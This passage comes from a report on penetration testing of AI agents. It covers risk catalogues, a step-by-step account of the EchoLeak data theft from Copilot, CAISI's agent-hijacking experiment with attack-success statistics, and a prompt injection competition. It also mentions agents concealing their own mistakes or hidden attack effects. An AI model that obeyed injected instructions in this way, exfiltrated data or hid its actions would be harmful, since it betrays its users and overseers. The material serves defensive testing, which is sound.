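| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident summary persuades an employee to approve a false claim | ATT&CK: Social Engineering (partial) |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals its own mistaken payments | **No counterpart** |

The close matches are in the software around the model, meaning accounts, suppliers, code and messages. Testers can use most of their existing methods on these. The partial matches need more care. For example, a false note resembles stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves a visitor's malicious input and later runs it in someone else's browser. Both do their damage later, but testers can't find the false note by searching the notes for code, because it is an ordinary English sentence.

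Like Agent Goal Hijack, Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents have no counterpart in ATT&CK, but for a different reason. ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do, and both of these risks can arise without an attacker.

Some of the gaps may close as MITRE adds AI techniques to ATT&CK. Those added in version 19 concern attackers who use AI, for instance to write phishing messages, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announce further AI-focused techniques in version 20. But as long as ATT&CK remains a catalogue of adversaries, it will have no natural place for an agent that causes damage unprompted.

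### How ATLAS has grown

A list of attacks on agents goes out of date quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, released in autumn 2025. By November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, there were 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies. CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. The combined number of techniques and sub-techniques therefore rose by about half in roughly eight months. The number of tactics rose only from 15 to 16, with the addition of Lateral Movement, and MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, still contains 16.

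Much of the growth concerns agents. Version 5.0.0 included 14 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with Zenity, such as planting instructions in an agent's memory, finding out which tools it has, and sending stolen data out through one of them. Zenity sells security products for agents, so it benefits from a longer list of threats, but the OpenClaw attacks used several of these techniques within months. In May 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported that MITRE had moved to monthly releases. A test report that cites ATLAS should therefore name the release, as it would name the version of the model.

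MITRE also labels each technique by the evidence for it:

- *Feasible*: researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized*: a real attacker has used it in an actual incident.

Most techniques in the OpenClaw table are labeled Demonstrated, but supply chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools are labeled Realized. A tester with five days may reasonably use these labels to prioritize, testing the Realized techniques first.

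MITRE's maturity labels are easy to misread as probabilities, and MITRE encourages this by calling maturity "a proxy for real-world likelihood". In release 2026.07, for example, an attacker's use of preprints to research a target is Demonstrated, while the use of journals and conference proceedings is only Feasible. This is probably because MITRE has a case study that involves a preprint and none that involves a journal, rather than because attackers avoid published papers. The label also doesn't distinguish a technique that one criminal used once from one that criminals use every day.

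### MAESTRO: layers instead of attacks

In February 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO, a method for working out the threats to a particular system. It divides the system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users and other agents. The analyst considers what could go wrong in each layer, then looks for threats that cross from one to another. The Alliance gives examples of threats for each layer, but it doesn't maintain a catalogue of observed techniques with identifiers and case studies.

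For the refund agent, the foundation model is the model the shop rents, the emails and notes belong to data operations, and the program that joins them into a single text is the framework. Evaluation and observability would include the shop's logs. That last category is useful because a tester working from a list of attacks could easily forget to check whether the logs record what the agent did.

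MAESTRO's layers help show where HiddenLayer's attack could be blocked. The hostile page arrives as data, the framework fails to separate it from OpenClaw's own control markers, and the infrastructure lets the resulting command run. A defence at any of these points might have stopped the attack. ATLAS is better for recording what the attacker did. However, MAESTRO's results depend heavily on the analyst. Two people could apply it to the same agent and produce lists of threats with different names and little overlap, and the shop would have no easy way to compare them.

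### From a category to a test

A risk category such as "Agent Goal Hijack" names a danger, but a test also needs an input and a rule for deciding whether the system failed. OWASP has separate guides for this, and comparing two of their tests shows how much harder it is to write that rule for an agent.

The *Web Security Testing Guide* has a test for SQL injection. The tester finds every field that might reach a database query and adds a single quote (') to the input. If the application doesn't filter it out, the query usually breaks and produces an error. To confirm the flaw, the tester can send one condition that is always true and another that is always false, then compare the responses. If they differ in the expected way, the database is executing the tester's input.

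OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, first published in November 2025, includes a test for indirect prompt injection. The tester plants instructions in material the application will read, such as a web page or a document, gets the application to process it, and checks whether the application follows the instructions. To test the refund agent, the tester could use the white-text email.

In the database test, a single quotation mark can reveal the flaw because it has a fixed meaning in the database's language. English has no such character, so the agent's tester has to choose from countless possible wordings. The result can also be harder to see, because the agent may send a polite reply about the kettle while saving the false approval in its notes. The tester therefore has to read the tool logs as well as the reply. Two competent testers could follow the same instructions and reach opposite conclusions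 if they choose different wordings or run them a different number of times.

MITRE is working on part of this problem. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks that automatically emulate attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. The user can select the model. Fixed playbooks would let a second tester repeat the first one's work, but a developer could train an agent to resist the wordings in the playbook and leave it vulnerable to attacks worded differently.

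### Overlaps and expert votes

The categories overlap as well. The white-text email redirects the refund agent's goal, makes it misuse its refund tool and poisons its memory, so it could count as ASI01, ASI02 or ASI06. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) puts HiddenLayer's attack under ASI01, though the attack's lasting effect is the poisoned file. If one testing firm classifies such attacks by how they start and another by what they damage, differences between their counts in each category will mostly reflect that choice, and a client will learn little about the agent by comparing them.

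ATLAS has the same problem despite its finer categories. In MITRE's OpenClaw table, "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application", "Drive-by Compromise" and "LLM Prompt Injection" have the same description of the weakness: search results, messages and third-party skills inject instructions that the agent executes. A tester who tried all three techniques, which are listed under two tactics, might have run only one distinct test.

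The order of OWASP's list deserves caution too. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe hundreds of contributors, thousands of comments and a review board that included staff from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. This is good evidence that many informed people take these risks seriously, but much weaker evidence of how often each one occurs. In their announcement, they call the risks "not theoretical" but give an example for only six of the ten, with none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09.

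OWASP had more data for its older list, which covers web applications. For the 2021 edition, it chose eight of the ten categories from data that testing organisations had contributed and the other two from a survey of practitioners. It kept the survey because testers can't count a flaw until they know how to look for it, so the data lag behind practice. The same argument supports relying on expert judgement for agents, at least for now. But ASI01's higher position on the agent list is not a reason to give it ten times the testing budget of ASI10.

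### What shared names are good for

The best defence of these lists is that they are meant to provide a shared vocabulary, not to serve as tests. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that without one, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. If the shop hires one firm this year and another the next, and both use ATLAS identifiers, it can see whether the second firm repeated the first one's attacks. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft maintained by the project's community, is built on ATLAS, so an outside researcher can report a new attack in terms the maintainers already use. Auditors also benefit, and the AIUC-1 certificate for agents draws on the same lists.

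Shared names also make omissions easier to notice. If a report covers every OWASP category except Cascading Failures, the client can see the gap and ask why. Without the list, the client might never think to ask about cascading failures.

A filled row can mislead readers about how thoroughly a threat was tested. According to a case study of 144 Windows detection rules in the *Blog Posts* of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a mapping to ATT&CK does not by itself show how deep or how good the coverage is. The refund agent's testers could honestly mark indirect prompt injection as tested after trying a single email in white text. A more useful entry would include how many wordings they tried, how many times they ran each one, and which tools the agent had at the time.

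## A flaw that penetration testing handles well: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Established security testing methods suit some flaws in AI systems quite well, such as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An outsider could use EchoLeak to steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025, and it became public that June as CVE-2025-32711. They were doing independent research rather than a commissioned penetration test, but they produced the kind of finding that clients pay penetration testers for.

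### How the data got out

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the company's material and adding what it finds to the model's input. The discoverers' report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), lists the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats among that material. Only employees could question Copilot, but anyone could get text into its input by emailing one of them.

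Copilot could not send email itself, so the attacker also needed a way to get the data out. The full chain had six steps:

1. *Pass the input filter.* Microsoft used a classifier to catch prompt injections. The researchers worded their email as instructions to the employee, without mentioning AI, and the classifier let it through.
2. *Get retrieved.* The email had no effect until Copilot found it while answering a question. The researchers made it long and gave it sections on common workplace subjects, so that some part of it would match many different questions.
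3. *Get obeyed.* The email told the model to pick the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. *Pass the output filter.* Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. But Markdown, the formatting language it used, allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them.
5. *Avoid the click.* An employee would still have had to click the link. The researchers made the model produce an image instead, because a browser requests images automatically, and the request itself would carry the data.
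6. *Pass the browser's restrictions.* Copilot's web page allowed images only from a list of approved domains. One of these hosted a Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the browser sent the request to Teams, which forwarded it to the attacker.

The email also told the model not to mention it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, notes that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

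Ravia accurately calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The first working version required the employee to click a link, and another required them to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site. The researchers kept looking until they found a route that required neither. Good penetration testers also return to discovery after each partial success.

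### Old flaws and a new one

An experienced web tester would recognise the last three steps. Filters that catch one way of writing something but miss another are a very old problem. So is server-side request forgery, in which a trusted server fetches whatever address a stranger supplies. Reddy and Gujral place the Teams step in this category of OWASP's list for web applications. The list of approved image sources included every address under teams.microsoft.com, so a tester reviewing it would have good reason to check what each service there could be made to do.

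The third step is specific to language models, since an ordinary mail program doesn't follow instructions in a message to search its owner's files. Ravia calls this a "scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent, and argues that defenders need narrower categories than "prompt injection" to design defences. Ravia compares it to the stack overflow, a type of memory flaw for which engineers developed a specific defence once they had distinguished it from the broader family of buffer overflows. Aim sold a product to block scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to want the category, but the distinction is still useful because it directs attention to what the email could reach instead of how the attacker worded it.

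EchoLeak needed both kinds of flaw. The gaps in the link filter and the image policy would have leaked nothing if the model had ignored the email. If the filter or the policy had worked, the model might still have followed the email's instructions, but the secret would have stayed in the chat window of an employee who was already allowed to see it. A web tester who examined only the page might have rated the Teams service as a minor problem, and an AI red team that examined only the model might have recorded an odd answer, but neither would have found that an attacker could steal company data.

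Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack of its kind, but Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In Willison's account, the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. It is useful for a client to check for this combination before hiring a tester, and a great many agents would have all three.

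### From report to fix

The researchers demonstrated a complete path from an outsider's email to stolen data, which made the finding much easier to act on than a general warning that Copilot might follow hidden instructions. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had begun repairs by April and fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Public disclosure followed on 11 June. In the advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft described the flaw as fully mitigated, listed it as not exploited, and told users they didn't need to take any action. It said it had issued the CVE only for transparency.

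Microsoft, which assigned the identifier, rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, or Critical. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or High, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports. The scoring details in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* show that Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some data, while the database's analysts judged that it did neither. They agreed on everything else, including that the attack was easy, needed no account and exposed confidential data.

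Many disagreements over ordinary software are just as large, and this one did not delay the repair. The process worked well overall, because private disclosure gave Microsoft time to fix the flaw before criminals could read about it. However, customers remained exposed for about four months without knowing.

### What a retest can establish

If a tester resends the original email after the fix and no data leaves, the test shows that the chain is broken, but not where. Microsoft might have closed the gap in the link filter, or it might only have trained the classifier to recognise this wording.

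A better retest checks each step separately, and the results vary a good deal in strength:

| Step | Kind of flaw | What a successful retest shows |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses the email | Specific to language models | The classifier catches the wordings tried |
| Copilot retrieves an outsider's email with internal files | Design of the application | Copilot now keeps the two apart |
| Model obeys the email | Specific to language models | The model ignored these wordings on these runs |
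| Output filter misses a link format | Conventional | The filter catches every format Markdown allows |
| Browser loads the image | Conventional | The page requests no images from unapproved sites |
| Teams service forwards the request | Conventional | The service refuses outside addresses |

Testers can check the conventional steps without getting the model to follow the attacker's instructions. They can put the malicious answer, including its image, straight into the chat page as if Copilot had written it, and watch whether the browser sends a request. The test is repeatable and gives a clear pass or fail. A customer's testers have less access than Microsoft's, but they could probably run a similar test by openly asking Copilot to include such an image in an answer.

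Even if every step passes, closing this path does not stop the model from following other hidden instructions. Microsoft has since disclosed more Copilot flaws that could leak information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one from October 2025 with the same 9.3 score as EchoLeak, and its *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists one from March 2026 that scored 7.1 and required some action by the user. It is unclear how much either had in common with EchoLeak, but Microsoft described both EchoLeak and the March flaw as "AI command injection".

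A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that a hidden instruction in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address with their text included in it. The request came from the service's own computers, so the user's browser and employer might have had no trace of it. Microsoft's fixes for links and images would not have helped, because the data left in the agent's own web request. The flaw was fixed in early August 2025.

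### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually repair such a program, but David C thinks they can only reduce the risk with a language model, and that a system may be a poor place for one if its owners can't tolerate the remaining risk. EchoLeak's official label could therefore mislead an engineer, because *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from the Spanish cybersecurity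 institute INCIBE, files it under command injection, a class of flaw that developers normally fix permanently.

OpenAI reached much the same conclusion that month. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. This attacker tried each injection in a simulator, examined the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the attack. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it found, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

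This admission is fairly credible because it hardly helps OpenAI sell a browser agent. But The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams. Companies can train staff to recognise a scam, but only the developer can repair the model. The comparison may therefore shift responsibility onto users.

Later statements are consistent with that verdict. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, as EchoLeak's businesslike email did. In June, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In its interim advice of August 2026, the Centre told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model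 or agent framework (reported in Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

Models have nevertheless become much harder to hijack. OpenAI's October 2026 system card gave GPT-6 Sol, the model for paying ChatGPT users, 97.13% on tests of indirect prompt injection and GPT-6 Luna, the free model, 95.80%, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Even with scores this high, an attacker may succeed by sending a thousand emails, which can be done for almost nothing. "Never" may also prove too strong, since David C's argument rests on how current models work, and a different design might separate instructions from data. Until someone builds one, a tester can't certify that a model will ignore every hidden instruction.

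### Limiting what the model can do

The client may not need that certificate, because if software outside the model stops data from leaving, it matters much less whether the model follows instructions in an email. Ordinary testing can verify that software. David C recommends such safeguards, which apply fixed rules to what the system may do. In its August advice, the Centre likewise recommends blocking network connections by default where possible, allowing only those the task needs, and giving each agent only the credentials it requires.

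Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion about EchoLeak. They compare defences and judge that labelling outside text for the model would not have prevented the zero-click theft by itself, but that a strict policy on image sources would have. This is a plausible prediction, but they ran no experiments to test it.

This argument seems largely right, and it is the best case for using conventional penetration testers on agents. But testers have to establish what every approved service will do with the data it receives, including whether it will pass the data on. Checking that a list of approved destinations exists is not enough, because Microsoft had such a list and EchoLeak still let data out through a service on it.

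Restrictions also make agents less useful. David C cites the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Copilot could not consult internal files while reading a supplier's email, so it could not compare the supplier's offer with the company's existing contract. The refund agent's job is mostly reading customers' emails, and it would lose its refund tool whenever it read one.

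The shop could compromise by letting the agent request refunds while ordinary code decides whether to pay them. The code would check that the order exists, that the customer paid for it and that nobody has already refunded it. Testers could send false requests straight to this code, with no model involved, and get the same result every time. But the code could not check whether the kettle was broken, or stop a hidden instruction from making the agent give a customer false information in an otherwise ordinary reply.

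## Repeating the same attack: the US government's agent hijacking experiment

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The lower this rate is, the more runs a tester needs before calling an attack a failure. In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published an experiment on how much the rate depends on who writes the attacks and how many attempts they get. The model in the experiment is long out of date, and current models are much harder to hijack, but testers can still calculate the number of runs they need in the same way.

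### The simulated office

CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework. *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich, describes a first version with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The framework's four environments simulate an office workspace, a bank account, a travel booking service and the chat service Slack. In each security test case, the agent encounters an attacker's instruction while doing a legitimate job, such as summarising unread emails.

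Fixed code decides whether the attack succeeded, so no second language model has to judge the result. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the code inspects the simulated environment after each run, for instance to see whether money has moved. AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task openly, as if the user had asked for it, to show whether the agent is able to do it. Without this check, an agent that lacked the skill to carry out the attack would look secure. Testers of the refund agent could do the same by checking the payment log after every run and confirming that the agent can pay a justified refund.

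CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending the framework. They fixed bugs in the test cases and dropped some low-quality tasks, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. They also added more damaging goals for the attacker, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI often got the agent to do these things.

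### From 11% to 81%

The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In AgentDojo's results, it was among the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had held back, so the attacks could not succeed just by fitting the tasks they were written for. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

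The 81% is the best result among several attacks, and selecting it afterwards probably inflates it a little, but that can't explain a gap of 70 percentage points. The model was the same in both measurements, so a tester who only replayed published attacks would have accurately reported that even the best of them failed about nine times in ten, and the client would not have known how exposed it was. Running the old attack a thousand times would have measured the 11% more precisely without uncovering the new one.

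### Twenty-five attempts

CAISI next looked at five malicious tasks that varied widely in seriousness. The mildest was sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient. The worst was emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. The other three were running a malicious script, sending a two-factor authentication code to an outsider, and the personalised phishing.

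With one attempt each, the average success rate across the five tasks was 57%. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted a task as a success if any attempt worked, the average rose to 80%.

That is a large increase, but much smaller than simple probability would predict. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

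1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.57, the chance that all k = 25 attempts fail is 0.43^25, less than one in a billion. If every task had this same rate, CAISI should have seen a success rate of almost 100% after 25 attempts.

The likely reason is that the average combines attacks that nearly always work with attacks that almost never do. For example, if four tasks each succeeded 71% of the time and the fifth never did, the average would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. CAISI did find large differences in success rates between tasks, with some well above 57% and others well below it. Success may also have varied within a task, if an attack worked while the agent was doing some jobs but not others.

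Testers therefore have to measure the success rate for each attack and goal separately and apply the formula to each, rather than to an average over different attacks. CAISI also recommends reporting tasks separately because they do very different amounts of harm. The malicious script was highly successful and highly dangerous. The theft of a large amount of data succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 40% chance of working at least once in 25 attempts.

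The next table gives the chance of at least one success for some other rates, assuming independent attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

Emails cost almost nothing to send, so the right-hand columns apply to the shop. If an attacker had to bribe an employee for each attempt, columns further to the left would apply.

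### What a clean result rules out

Testers usually have the opposite problem. They run an attack n times, it never works, and they want to know how high the true rate could still be. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

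This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 20 clean runs it is about 14%. An attack that works one time in seven would go undetected in 20 runs about 5% of the time. For more than about 20 runs, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation. The costs below assume 10 cents a run, as in the earlier refund agent example.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still compatible | Cost per attack |
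|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $0.10 |
| 20 | 14% | $2 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $5 |
| 299 | 1% | $29.90 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $299.50 |

Even 299 runs of one attack are affordable. Running 40 attacks that many times costs about $1,200, and 299 runs may be infeasible for a complicated agent that takes an hour per task.

If an attack fails in all 20 of a tester's runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who makes 20 attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At the highest rate the tests allow, that chance is 95% whenever the attacker makes as many attempts as the tester, because both calculations use the same expression. To show that an attacker with 25 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester needs about 1,460 runs with no successes, or 58 times as many as the attacker. Few clients would pay for that many runs on every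 attack, which is another reason to enforce the most important limits in ordinary code.

These figures apply to one attack under one set of conditions, so a new wording has to be tested separately. Given the jump from 11% to 81%, a tester with 2,000 runs would probably do better to try many wordings about ten times each, then repeat those that worked or nearly worked, than to use every run on a handful of emails. If a wording works on a tenth of runs, ten tries have a 65% chance of at least one success.

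### When runs are not independent

This arithmetic fails if one run influences another, which happens easily with an agent. For example, if the first email plants a false approval in the refund agent's notes, the second attack is more likely to succeed. The agent might instead note that the sender looks suspicious, which would make it look safer in every later run than it would be on first contact with a real attacker. Testers can prevent both problems by restoring the same copy of the notes before each run.

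Runs can also be too similar. Many models have a setting that reduces the randomness in their output. If randomness is low enough, 20 runs of the same email may give little more information than one run, and the upper limit is then closer to 95% than to 14%. The test should use the same settings as the live agent.

A subtler version of this problem arises when testers add up runs of different attacks. Suppose they write 20 emails, run each one 15 times and see no success in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1%. If the wording almost entirely determines whether an attack works, the 15 repeats add little, and the upper limit for similar emails is near 14%, as it would be after 20 runs. The right limit is probably somewhere in between, and even this assumes that the 20 emails are a fair sample of what attackers would write, which they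 rarely are.

Real attackers also learn from their failures. If they improve each email, the success rate rises with every attempt and the formula underestimates the danger. It overestimates the danger if the shop blocks a sender after three suspicious messages. Sending identical emails can't measure either effect, so the report should state whether the test allowed the attacker to adapt and whether the shop's monitoring was on.

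### "Not reproduced" and "fixed"

Engineers often close a security report as "not reproduced" after a few failed attempts. This is reasonable for an ordinary exploit tested on the right version of the software, but it can miss an attack that works on an AI agent only some of the time. Suppose a tester reports an email that hijacks the refund agent on one run in ten, and the shop's engineer tries it three times. There is a 73% chance (0.9^3) that all three attempts will fail and the engineer will dismiss a real flaw. The engineer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the hijack at least once.

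The report can prevent this by giving the number of successes and the number of runs, such as "3 of 30", along with the agent's settings and the log of a successful run. One recorded payment to a stranger proves that the agent can be hijacked, even if later attempts fail.

Retest results should be compared with the attack's success rate before the repair. Suppose the attack originally worked on 30% of runs. If the repair did nothing, 20 clean runs would happen by luck less than once in a thousand retests, so the shop could be confident that the repair had helped. It could not yet call the flaw fixed, because the attack might still work on as many as 14% of runs. If the original rate was only 10%, a useless repair would pass the same retest 12% of the time, so a pass would be weak evidence of any improvement. Rare flaws therefore need longer retests than common ones, although they look less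 urgent and the client may be less willing to pay.

Instead of "fixed", the testers could more accurately write "no success in 299 runs; rate below 1% for this email at 95% confidence". They should also try some new wordings. Neither step is necessary for a repair in ordinary code.

### Developers' published rates

Several developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany new models, and some of these rates allow for repeated attempts. The most useful come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, because both Anthropic and OpenAI report results on it after 15 attempts.

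OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a set of 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or call other tools. The attack success rate is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the kinds of harmful behaviour. The Decoder reports the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. VentureBeat took the older figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from that model's February card, which covered up to 200 attempts.

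| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
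| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |

The first two rows show the same pattern as CAISI's experiment. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The measured rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios were evidently much harder than others.

Both companies improved quickly. Opus 5 looks safer than Astra, but the gap is only meaningful if Gray Swan used the same attacks and comparable safeguards for both. OpenAI says the attacks in its test came from competitions held in early 2026 and that it tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

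Safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5% in Anthropic's tests of a browser agent running on Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat. A business that rents a model should therefore ask which safeguards were on when the developer measured the rate, and whether it will get the same ones.

The type of agent matters about as much. Opus 4.6, which did badly in a graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but if those scenarios are a fair sample, up to 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable. We can't infer much from either result about an agent that reads complaints and pays refunds.

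Success rates are harder to interpret when they are reported without the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's own automated tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an average per attack. If every attack had the same 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once 3% of the time with 15 attempts and 88% of the time with 1,000. The attacks surely vary in their chance of success, so these figures are only rough illustrations. On the other hand, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working system. An attacker also has to get the text in front of the agent, and the agent needs a tool that can do harm.

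Comparisons over time are difficult because the tests keep changing. In April 2026, the only prompt injection figure OpenAI gave for GPT-5.5 was 0.963, against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Its predecessor had scored 0.998. By September, OpenAI had dropped that test because recent models had saturated it. The models change just as fast. Anthropic released the successors described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

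The choice of model still matters. A year after its experiment, CAISI noted that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remained more vulnerable to hijacking than the leading American ones. A shop could sensibly use published hijacking rates to choose between models and plan its test. If the rates are low, its testers will need more runs to find anything, and 20 runs without a successful hijacking would be expected against a model like Opus 5 whether or not the shop had set up its agent well.

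## Hundreds of attackers against 13 models: the prompt injection competition published in 2026

A small team can run the same email hundreds of times, but it can only think of a limited number of different emails. A competition produces more varied attacks by paying a crowd to target the same agents. Gray Swan ran one in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once.

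Gray Swan had already held a similar contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou counts 60,000 policy violations in that contest, or one for every 25 chats. The contest covered only agents that call tools, and an attack counted even if the agent reported what it had done. The later competition added coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also gave no sign of it. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4% in the earlier contest, but the rules differ too much for that to show an improvement.

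### What the participants had to do

The organisers built 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-using agents, 15 with coding agents and 8 with computer-using agents. Each began partway through a conversation between a user and an agent. The participant wrote text for one fixed place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a marketing email, a product review or a comment in a code file. The organisers fixed the harmful action in advance and kept it close to the agent's ordinary work. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

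Participants knew more than most criminals would, because they could read the whole conversation before their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

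### Hidden success

The organisers used two checks to decide whether an attack had worked. A program compared the agent's tool calls, commands or clicks with the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The organisers based the pass mark on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data, so the language model's check is less firm than the program's.

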